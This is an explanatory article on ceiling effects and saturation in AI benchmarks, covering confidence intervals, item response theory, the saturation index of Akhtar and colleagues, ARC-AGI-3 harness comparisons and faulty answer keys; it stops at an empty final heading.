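# Ceiling effects in AI benchmarks, and how graded difficulty and graded evidence keep tests informative

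## What a benchmark score measures and why it says less near the top

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do. On most benchmarks, each item counts as either right or wrong, and the published score is accuracy, the share of items the model got right. The score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory during the test and limits the number of attempts. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if both are tested with the same harness.

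Most of the interest lies in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, but these are the first models that a test of fixed difficulty fails to tell apart. This is usually called a ceiling effect, where differences between test-takers become unmeasurable because their scores are close to the maximum. If half of a school class scores 100% on an exam, the teacher knows that those pupils have mastered the exam but cannot rank them, even though the best of them may be far ahead of the rest. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. If preschool children sit an intelligence test written for adults, nearly all of them will score close to the minimum, whatever the differences between them.

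*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) introduces SimBench, a test of 47 planning tasks in which a model has to respect a user's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, earned a perfect score on 2 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, earned one on 35. Further improvement in Claude's planning could raise its score on only the remaining 12. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its top models crowd near the ceiling like this and their scores no longer distinguish them.

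### Accuracy and its error

HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 164 programming problems. Few people care about those 164 problems as such. They stand in for programming problems in general, and another equally good set would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the accuracy that the model would have over that whole population. The standard error is the typical size of the miss. For an accuracy p on n independent items,

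standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval. A model that scores 50% on HumanEval has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and an interval from about 42% to 58%.

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If each model answers its own sample of items, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 164 items per model and scores near 50%, that is about 5.5 points, so the scores must differ by about 11 points to reach 1.96 standard errors. A test's resolution is the smallest difference in ability it can reliably detect. Published comparisons often ignore resolution, and Miller notes that papers customarily print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be luck.

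The formula gives a smaller standard error for a model near the top because p(1 − p) shrinks towards either end of the scale. At 99% on the same 164 items, the standard error is 0.8 points, which makes the test look more precise.

Some of that precision is an artefact of the rule of 1.96 standard errors, which rests on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the rule fails on small tests. When a model gets every item right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty. When a model gets 99 of 100 right, the interval extends above 100%. In simulated 100-item tests, with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either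 a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. By the Wilson formula, a perfect score on 20 items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%, and a perfect score on 100 items with one as low as 96%.

Better confidence intervals do not restore a benchmark's ability to distinguish between models near the top of the scale. As scores rise, the gap between two models shrinks faster than the error does.

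### The item response curve

Showing this takes a model of how success depends on ability. Psychometricians developed item response theory for educational tests from the 1950s onwards. It places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item on a single scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

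The item response curve plots a model's chance of solving an item against the model's ability. It is S-shaped and climbs from 0 towards 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a model with ability 2.2 units above the item's difficulty succeeds 90% of the time, and one 4.6 units above succeeds 99% of the time. Beyond that point, even a large gain in ability hardly changes the success rate.

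Item information measures how much one item narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In the one-parameter item response model, it equals P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This is also the slope of the curve of P against ability. Item information is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. An item at 99% therefore carries about a twenty-fifth of the information of an item at 50%, because the tester learns almost nothing from a correct answer that was almost certain.

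Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a total of 25, for a standard error of 0.2 on the ability scale. At 99%, the total is 0.99 and the standard error is about 1. The error in ability is therefore about five times larger at 99% than at 50%, even though the error in accuracy is smaller.

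The formula is symmetrical, so an item that a model solves 1% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 99% of the time. A single success on a very hard problem is still impressive, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, grants that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But the tester has to expect a failure, which would provide no information, and once the model starts to succeed, the ordinary statistical standards apply again.

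### Two models half a unit apart

If two models' abilities differ by 0.5, the stronger model's odds of success on every item are exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times the weaker model's. If the weaker model scores 50%, its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 1.65 to 1, which is a success rate of 62.2%, so the gap is 12.2 points. With n items for each model, the standard error of the gap is √((0.250 + 0.235)/n), where 0.250 and 0.235 are the values of P(1 − P) for the weaker and stronger models. The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when n is about 125.

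If the same two models take an easier test on which the weaker one scores 99%, its odds are 99 to 1 and the stronger model's are 163 to 1, or 99.4%. The gap falls to 0.4 points, the two variances sum to 0.016, and n is about 4,000. The following values lie between these two cases.

| Weaker model's accuracy | Stronger model's accuracy | Gap in points | Item information (weaker model) | Items needed for a gap of 1.96 standard errors |
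|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 0.25 | about 125 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 0.16 | about 225 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 0.09 | about 420 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 0.0475 | about 820 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.0099 | about 4,000 |

A small difference in ability produces a gap in accuracy proportional to P(1 − P), the slope of the curve. The standard error is proportional only to the square root of P(1 − P). The number of items needed to detect the difference therefore grows roughly as one over the item information, P(1 − P), and most of the growth comes in the last few points below 100%.

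These counts are lenient, because if the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall below that threshold by chance about half the time and miss significance. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which Miller calls the power of the test. This takes about twice as many items, or roughly 250 at a score of 50% and more than 8,000 at 99%. Bowyer and colleagues' concern about small tests hardly applies to the last row of the table, since 4,000 items at 99% still produce about 40 failures. It would matter a great deal if the same comparison used 100 items and produced one failure.

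### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that each model answers a separate sample of items, that the items are independent and equally hard, and that no model can guess the answer.

Benchmark questions are often not independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was about three times the figure that assumes independence, so the 9,622 questions are roughly as precise as 1,000 independent ones. The same adjustment nearly doubled the error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

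The table is also simplified by treating all items as equally difficult. At a given average score, this overstates the information from a test whose items vary in difficulty. If a model always solves ninety items and has an even chance on each of ten others, its expected score is 95% and the total information is 2.5. If it had a 95% chance on each of the hundred items, its expected score would be the same, but the total information would be 4.75.

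The assumption of separate samples is the easiest to drop, because most benchmarks give every model the same items. The tester can then compare two models item by item. If the same items are hard for both, the random choice of items affects their scores alike and cancels out of the difference. Miller shows that how much pairing reduces the variance depends on how far the same items are hard for both models. Pairing would not help if all items were equally hard, but real benchmarks vary in difficulty, and models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Wang measured the effect on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), about half of what separate samples would give.

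For the same gaps in accuracy, that halves the counts in the example, to about 60 items and about 2,000, if the pattern holds so close to the ceiling. The ratio between the counts barely changes, and it would stay large however much the models agreed. Even if the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does, plus a little more, an exact test at the 5% level needs at least six items that only the stronger model solves. To yield six such items, a test needs about 50 items in total if the gap is 12.2 points, and about 1,500 if it is 0.4 points.

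Pairing reduces what Wang calls data noise, which comes from the choice of items. It leaves prediction noise, which arises because a language model can give a different answer each time it sees the same item. Prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, and the tester can reduce it without adding items by asking each question many times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, with scores near 50%, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points for separate samples, 8 points for paired ones, and 2 to 4 points for paired comparisons with averaging.

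Near the ceiling, averaging over repeated attempts helps more when failures are random than when they recur on the same items. If a model has a 1% chance of failing any attempt at any item, ten attempts at each of 400 items give about as much information as one attempt at each of 4,000. If it always fails the same four items and never fails the other 396, more attempts only confirm those four failures, and comparisons with other models still depend on four items.

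### More parameters, and a single number for ability

Items differ in more than difficulty. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter curve,

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here a is discrimination, the steepness of the curve. The guess rate c is the success rate of a model with no relevant ability, about 0.25 on a multiple-choice item with four options. The upper limit d, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility, is the success rate that even the ablest model approaches, and it lies below 1 if, for instance, the item is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. The item information becomes

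I = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

which reduces to P(1 − P) when a and d are 1 and c is 0.

Guessing reduces information mainly in the middle of the curve. For a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, a guess rate of 0.25 lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15. An upper limit on the success rate reduces information mainly at the top. For an item that a model would otherwise solve 99% of the time, a limit of 0.95 lowers the information from 0.0099 to about 0.0016, because the occasional failures that any model would have now outnumber those that depend on ability. Doubling the discrimination a from 1 to 2 quadruples the information where ability matches difficulty, but lowers it from 0.10 to 0.07 two units above that point. A highly discriminating item is therefore of little use for telling apart models whose abilities are all well above its difficulty.

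Zhou and colleagues fitted this curve to twelve models' answers to 41,871 items from eleven benchmarks. The models ranged from small open ones to systems that were strong in late 2024, such as DeepSeek-V3. On the fitted scale, even the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. On the simple one-parameter curve, a model with an ability 2 units above the difficulty of the hardest items would answer 88% of them correctly, and a higher share of the others.

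Zhou and colleagues compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models with those of two public leaderboards based on human preferences. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.64 for weak and strong models together but fell to 0.24 when they removed the weak models, so much of the agreement had come from the easier task of telling strong models from weak ones. When they kept only the 1,000 items with the highest information, tau for the strong models rose to 0.90. With the 1,000 most discriminating items, it reached only 0.38, and the strong models' scores showed no measurable spread, as expected from items that separate models only within a narrow range of ability.

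The recovery is in the direction the theory predicts, but its exact size may not carry over to new models. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of seven models, or 21 pairs, so the rise from 0.24 to 0.90 amounts to about seven pairs changing order. Twelve right-or-wrong answers per item is also little data for estimating four parameters. Zhou and colleagues checked that their estimates stayed stable when they fitted random subsets of the items, but not whether the estimates would hold for a different set of models. They also selected the informative items using answers from the same models they then ranked.

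All of these curves represent each model's ability with a single number, which is a strong assumption. It implies that one underlying trait drives success on every item, so an item that is harder for one model is harder for all of them, at least as long as the curves do not cross. It also implies that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item does not help predict its success on another. A model that is excellent at code and poor at Chinese trivia violates the assumption, and the eleven benchmarks include both subjects. Zhou and colleagues hold, citing earlier work, that a single dimension is generally enough for language models. Wang is more doubtful and reports that two earlier studies, one of them Wang's own, found that item response theory did not work well on such data. Wang attributes this to prediction noise, meaning that a model's answer to the same item varies from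 one attempt to the next, so a few answers are not enough to determine the item's properties. The argument about information near the ceiling requires only that the curve flatten as success approaches its upper limit, so it can hold even if the model fits the data imperfectly.

### The same loss in a real test

Shah's study of SimBench shows the loss of resolution in a comparison of prompts rather than models. In each of the 47 tasks, a model plans something, such as a trip, for a synthetic user whose preferences at work, at home and elsewhere may conflict. The standard prompt describes these contexts in separate labelled blocks and adds a rule for which takes precedence. Shah compared it with five alternatives on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another language model scored each plan from 0 to 1 for how well it respected the preferences. For every comparison, Shah also computed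 the smallest effect that 47 tasks could detect with 80% power. The table gives the measured change from the standard prompt, with that threshold in brackets.

| Alternative prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | −0.357 (0.112) | −0.367 (0.114) | −0.418 (0.154) |
| Similar past decisions of the user | −0.210 (0.108) | −0.205 (0.099) | −0.144 (0.097) |
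| Labelled blocks, no precedence rule | −0.209 (0.105) | −0.106 (0.055) | −0.066 (0.066) |
| All preferences merged into one profile | −0.105 (0.080) | −0.064 (0.069) | −0.030 (0.058) |
| Standard prompt plus worked examples | +0.094 (0.078) | +0.028 (0.047) | +0.002 (0.017) |
| Effects above their threshold | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With the standard prompt, the three models averaged 0.710, 0.828 and 0.954, and the models with higher averages had fewer detectable effects. The row for worked examples follows the same arithmetic as the example of two models half a unit apart. From Llama to Claude, the detection threshold shrinks by a factor of between four and five, because scores near the ceiling vary less, but the effect shrinks by a factor of nearly fifty.

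Claude may really gain less from worked examples, rather than just having less room to improve its score. Shah generated the examples from the same user descriptions the model already had, and a strong model may not need a demonstration of a rule it can read. Within the models, Shah found that worked examples added 0.061 on tasks with more room for improvement and 0.022 on tasks with less. That supports the ceiling explanation, though the correlation is weak (0.24). The comparison across models is also uneven, because Llama and GPT-4o answered each task five times and Claude only once, which makes Claude's results noisier. GPT-4o was the judge, and its scores differed from a second judge's by 0.30 on average, more than most of the effects in the table. Shah argues that much of this bias cancels when the same judge scores two prompts for the same model. That is plausible for the direction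 of the effects, but less so for their exact size.

Shah estimates that detecting the effect of worked examples on GPT-4o would take about 130 tasks. By the same scaling, detecting an effect of 0.002 on Claude would take several thousand. Shah prefers making the tasks harder to adding more similar ones.

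## What counts as a saturated benchmark

People may call a benchmark saturated because models score very high on it or because it no longer separates the best models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses both definitions in an analysis of 39 models and 14 benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated once the best models pass 90%. It also measures how well a benchmark discriminates, using the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time, and treats the benchmark as saturated when that spread falls to zero. The two definitions can give different results. Scores of 91% and 99% on a large test both exceed 90% but are easy to tell apart, while models that all fail a test have almost no spread in their scores despite being far below 90%.

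*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines the two readings. It defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A benchmark can stagnate because current models share a limitation, because the scores are too noisy, or because the items are faulty, as with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Stagnation can end after a breakthrough in how models are built. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, in the slides for their conference talk on the paper.

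Both conditions apply to a particular group of models at a particular date. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that saturation also depends on the test protocol and how uncertain the scores are, so no single raw score can serve as the threshold.

The second condition is harder to check because the ceiling may lie below 100%, and nobody knows exactly where. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the record scores on five benchmarks and estimated each ceiling as the level where the curve flattened. The estimates were 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and an impossible 104% for HumanEval. Each curve was based on only seven to ten record scores, and for MMLU the flattening curve fitted barely better than a straight line.

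### Human level, mastery and contamination

Under some earlier definitions, a benchmark was saturated once models matched people. Akhtar and colleagues reject this criterion, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and partly because models can remain distinguishable after they pass the human score. If people average 70% on a test and three models score 75%, 83% and 91%, the test still ranks the models even though all three are above human level. Models can also be hard to tell apart while they all score far below what people easily reach.

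Mastery is the ability to reliably do the kind of task the benchmark is meant to represent. Whether a high score shows mastery depends on how well the items represent that task, which no statistic computed from the scores can establish. Two models with nearly the same score may still differ in how accurately they answer reworded questions or how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can cause saturation by letting models reach the ceiling without the ability the test is meant to measure. But models can also reach the ceiling without contamination, and contamination can widen the spread of scores if only one developer's training data contains the items. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat saturation, contamination and the validity of the benchmark as separate questions, each with its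 own evidence.

Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems than among 20 without. Their data cannot isolate the effect of contamination, because the quality problems also include wrong answer keys, ambiguous items and other faults, and the benchmarks with problems were older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the others.

### The saturation index

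To measure saturation across many benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compute an index from public leaderboards. It uses the scores of the top five models, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth, and the number of items n. The first step replaces n with a much smaller effective sample size:

n_eff = n^0.5

The second step is the standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth model, by the usual formula for separate samples:

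SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff)

The third step divides the observed gap by that error, and the last turns the ratio into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that.

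Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93% on a test of 1,000 items. The effective sample size is about 32, the standard error is 6.0 points, and R is 0.34. This gives an index of 0.89, at the upper end of the "high" range. If the calculation used all 1,000 items instead of 32, the standard error would be 1.1 points, R would be 1.88, and the index would be 0.03, which is "low". The values below keep both scores fixed and change only the number of items.

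| Items | Index with n^0.5 (the default) | Index with the full n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | below 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated. The square root usually overstates the real noise in the scores by a wide margin. For DROP, Miller's adjustment left the equivalent of about 1,000 independent questions, whereas the square root leaves 98. As a result, the index can be high even when the models differ by more than chance would explain. On 1,000 items, scores of 95% and 91.5% give an index of 0.73, although the gap is about three ordinary standard errors.

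Using the full sample size instead makes the index too low. If five models were equally able and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 1.6 standard errors on average, a gap that gives an index of only about 0.07. A benchmark whose top five models are truly equal would therefore usually rate as "low". The sample size must be reduced somewhat for the index to work at all, but sampling theory gives no particular reason to use an exponent of 0.5.

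### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then searched for others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, and ended with 60 benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every record.

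The index was very high for 14 of the 60 benchmarks and high for another 15. Akhtar and colleagues then tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate sooner.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturation in English-only tests, but these were older (48.9 against 32.9 months on average) |
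| Human-authored tests resist saturation better than synthetic or hybrid ones | Grouped by who wrote or selected the items | Less saturation in expert-curated tests of similar age; crowdsourced tests were more saturated but older; synthetic tests were less saturated but recent |
| Closed formats, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
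| Older and more widely adopted tests saturate faster | All 60 | More saturation with age; no significant link with adoption once age was taken into account |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster than others | 14 templated, 46 others | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

In a regression that included all these properties, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The index was higher for older benchmarks and lower for larger ones. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers optimise against a fixed test year after year until the best models converge, and that a small test then cannot detect the remaining differences. They add that their data do not identify the cause.

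### How well the findings hold up

The definition has a condition about the ceiling, but the index has no term for it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 98% or 40%. The index then measures only how tightly the models cluster. If the scores in the example were 52% and 50% instead of 95% and 93%, the index would rise from 0.89 to 0.97, because the standard error is largest in the middle of the scale. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that have stagnated below their ceilings. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and should not be taken to mean that a task is solved. They argue that saturation and stagnation are hard to separate because reliable estimates of ceilings and noise are rare. That is a fair defence of the index, but it means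 the index alone cannot establish that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated".

The negative association between test size and the index is partly built in, because the number of items is one of the inputs to the index. In the table of fixed scores, the index falls from 0.97 to 0.33 as the number of items grows, even though the models perform the same. The association has some meaning, since a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. But the regression of the index on test size largely reflects that fact, and it cannot show that models' scores differ more on large benchmarks. Including the number of items in the index also helps explain why the regression fits so closely, accounting for about 88% of the variation across only 60 benchmarks.

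Akhtar and colleagues checked how sensitive the index is to choices in its formula. They recomputed it with the top three models instead of five, with the full number of items (an exponent of 1), and with test size removed (an exponent of 0), and compared each version with the default.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default index | Benchmarks that stay in the same range |
|---|---|---|
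| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Exponent 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Exponent 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is stable. Even with an exponent of 0, the correlation is 0.88, so test size does not determine most of the ranking. The labels are much less stable, and about four in five benchmarks change range when the exponent changes. Akhtar and colleagues say that most moved only to a neighbouring range and that they intended the ranges as summaries rather than strict thresholds. Still, the count of 29 is a count of labels, so it depends on an exponent they chose for convenience.

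The result for private test sets is the least certain, because only four of the benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the study would show no benefit. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless describe the hypothesis that private test sets protect against saturation as rejected, and Akhtar and Reuel's slides list it among the myths that the study refutes. The data support a weaker claim, that secrecy does not always prevent saturation. This is to be expected, since models can improve at a type of task without having seen the particular items.

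Older benchmarks were more often saturated, as expected, but the difference was small. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those released in the past 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, and Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend was not statistically significant. If the 60 benchmarks were spread evenly over the three age groups, the standard error of that 12-point difference would be about 16 points. The association with age was more consistent in the joint regression. It may be more striking that over two in five of the newest benchmarks already had a high index.

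The study's abstract presents the benefit of expert curation as a main finding, but this too is tentative. Expert-curated tests resisted saturation better than other tests of similar age, and several were still unsaturated at the time of the study, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But the groups differed significantly in age, and experts may tend to write harder questions. In the body, Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert-driven design may help.

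All of these results also depend on the leaderboards, many of which omit recent models. Different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or scoring rules.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

AI systems went from failing ARC-AGI-3 almost completely to a score of 99.9% in about six months, but it is still debatable whether the benchmark is saturated. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which covered the launch in March 2026, reports that there were 135 games and that people had solved all of them without prior knowledge.

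The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. For each level, it is the square of the number of actions a human reference player needed divided by the number the model needed. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1% for that level. A model can't score above 100% on a level, even if it needs fewer actions than the human.

At launch, the four models that The Decoder lists scored 0.37%, 0.26%, 0.25% and 0.00%. Applying the formula of Akhtar and colleagues to the highest and lowest of these scores, with 135 items, gives an index of 0.96, or very high saturation. The benchmark had stagnated by their written definition, and in testing terms it showed a floor effect. Because the formula has no term for how close scores are to the ceiling, it can rate a benchmark as highly saturated even when models score near zero.

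Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose over the summer. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. The test's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the model again with two settings of its own. One kept the reasoning from step to step, and the other summarised old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison needs the same setup for everyone.

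When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

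| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

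The choice of harness also determines how much testers can learn from the test. The six effort settings can stand in for six competing models. With 135 items, the index for the top five settings is about 0.15 in the Standard harness and about 0.82 in the adapter. Some of the 135 games are public and do not count towards these scores, so both values should be somewhat higher, but the contrast would remain. In the Standard harness, a tester can see that more reasoning generally helps Astra, with an odd reversal at the lowest settings. In the adapter, scores are so close to the ceiling that nearly all of that difference disappears.

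Astra's scores in the adapter meet the condition about the ceiling, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as reaching it. The other condition concerns several top models, so one model cannot satisfy it alone. Neither condition holds in the Standard harness, where Astra was more than 37 points below the maximum and far ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had 30.16% on the leaderboard. ARC-AGI-3 therefore still separates models tested in the same way, even though Astra has reached the top of the scale using its developer's software.

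A later claim would weaken that conclusion if it holds up. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the company's own open-source harness. Two models from different developers would be at the ceiling, each with favourable software. But this is a vendor's report about its own product, and ARC Prize has warned against treating self-reported harness results as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Knowledge of the test items can enter through the harness as well as through the training data. In an experiment from the time of the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder.

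ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests models under the same conditions, so its score is the one needed to judge which model is better. The adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it, so its score also matters when estimating what a deployed system might be able to do.

### When saturation is good news

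A benchmark that every top model passes can't rank those models, but it may still be a useful test. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined capability, convergence near its ceiling can mean that models have learned to do the task reliably. A hospital using software to convert units of measurement needs to know that errors are rare enough and that the test covers the conversions its staff will ask for. It doesn't need the test to rank programs that are all excellent.

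This favourable reading is most plausible for narrow tasks, where a set of items can cover most of what matters, and weaker for broad abilities that a benchmark only samples. ARC Prize applies this distinction to its own test, ARC-AGI-3. It credits Astra with working out the rules of unfamiliar environments and reaching goals efficiently without instructions, as the test required. But it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic and the real world is neither. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts from independent researchers, who attribute the record score partly to the specialised harness.

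Even after a model has mastered a test, the score ceiling may hide further progress. Astra, in the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score hides most of this advantage because each level's score is capped at 100%. A future model that needed half as many actions as Astra would get almost the same score, but the recorded action counts would show the difference.

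Akhtar and Reuel think the worst case is saturation on a benchmark already known to be invalid, because it makes a question about a capability look settled when it is not. They see a particular risk in regulations that refer to fixed lists of benchmarks, because officials often cannot update the lists as fast as the tests lose their value. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide in advance when they will revise, extend or retire a benchmark, and that leaderboards publish the uncertainty and spread of the top scores next to the record score.

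## Faulty items and the highest score a test allows

A model that answers every question correctly will still score below 100% if some answers in the test's key are wrong. A test's true ceiling is the highest score a perfect answerer could get despite wrong answers in the key, ambiguous items and scoring errors. Krakauer estimated these ceilings from the shape of the curve of record scores, with little data. An audit, in which experts recheck the items and count the faults, is more direct.

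If an item is ambiguous, even a perfect answerer has to guess which reading the author intended, and with two equally plausible readings the guess is right half the time. Automated checks may be so strict that a working program fails them. If human raters set the standard, their disagreement limits how closely anyone can match it. On the four-parameter item response curve, each of these faults lowers an item's upper limit d, and the true ceiling is the average of d over the test. Checks that are too lax let incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores without any gain in ability.

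### A test with 6% wrong keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 60 of its keys are wrong. A perfect answerer matches the other 940, so the true ceiling is 94%. For any model, if f is the share of wrong keys, a is its accuracy on the sound items and m is the rate at which it matches the wrong keys,

score = (1 − f)a + fm

A perfect answerer gets all 940 correctly keyed items right (a = 1) and matches none of the 60 wrong keys (m = 0), so it scores 94%. A model that scores 96% must have matched at least 20 of the wrong keys, even if it got the other 940 items right. Those matches don't reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. Some may be chance, but blind guessing on four-option questions would match only about 15 of the 60. The model may also share the author's error, such as a misconception repeated in many textbooks, or it may have memorised the key from its training data.

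Near the ceiling, wrong answer keys also cause most recorded failures. A model that solves 80% of the sound items and matches none of the wrong keys fails 248 items, 24% of them because of the key. If it improves to 99% on the sound items, it fails about 69, 86% of them because of the key. Wrong keys can even reverse a ranking. Models that solve 97% and 99% of the sound items are 1.9 points apart on the whole test, but memorising half of the wrong keys would add 3 points to the weaker model's score and put it ahead.

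### Two audits of coding tests

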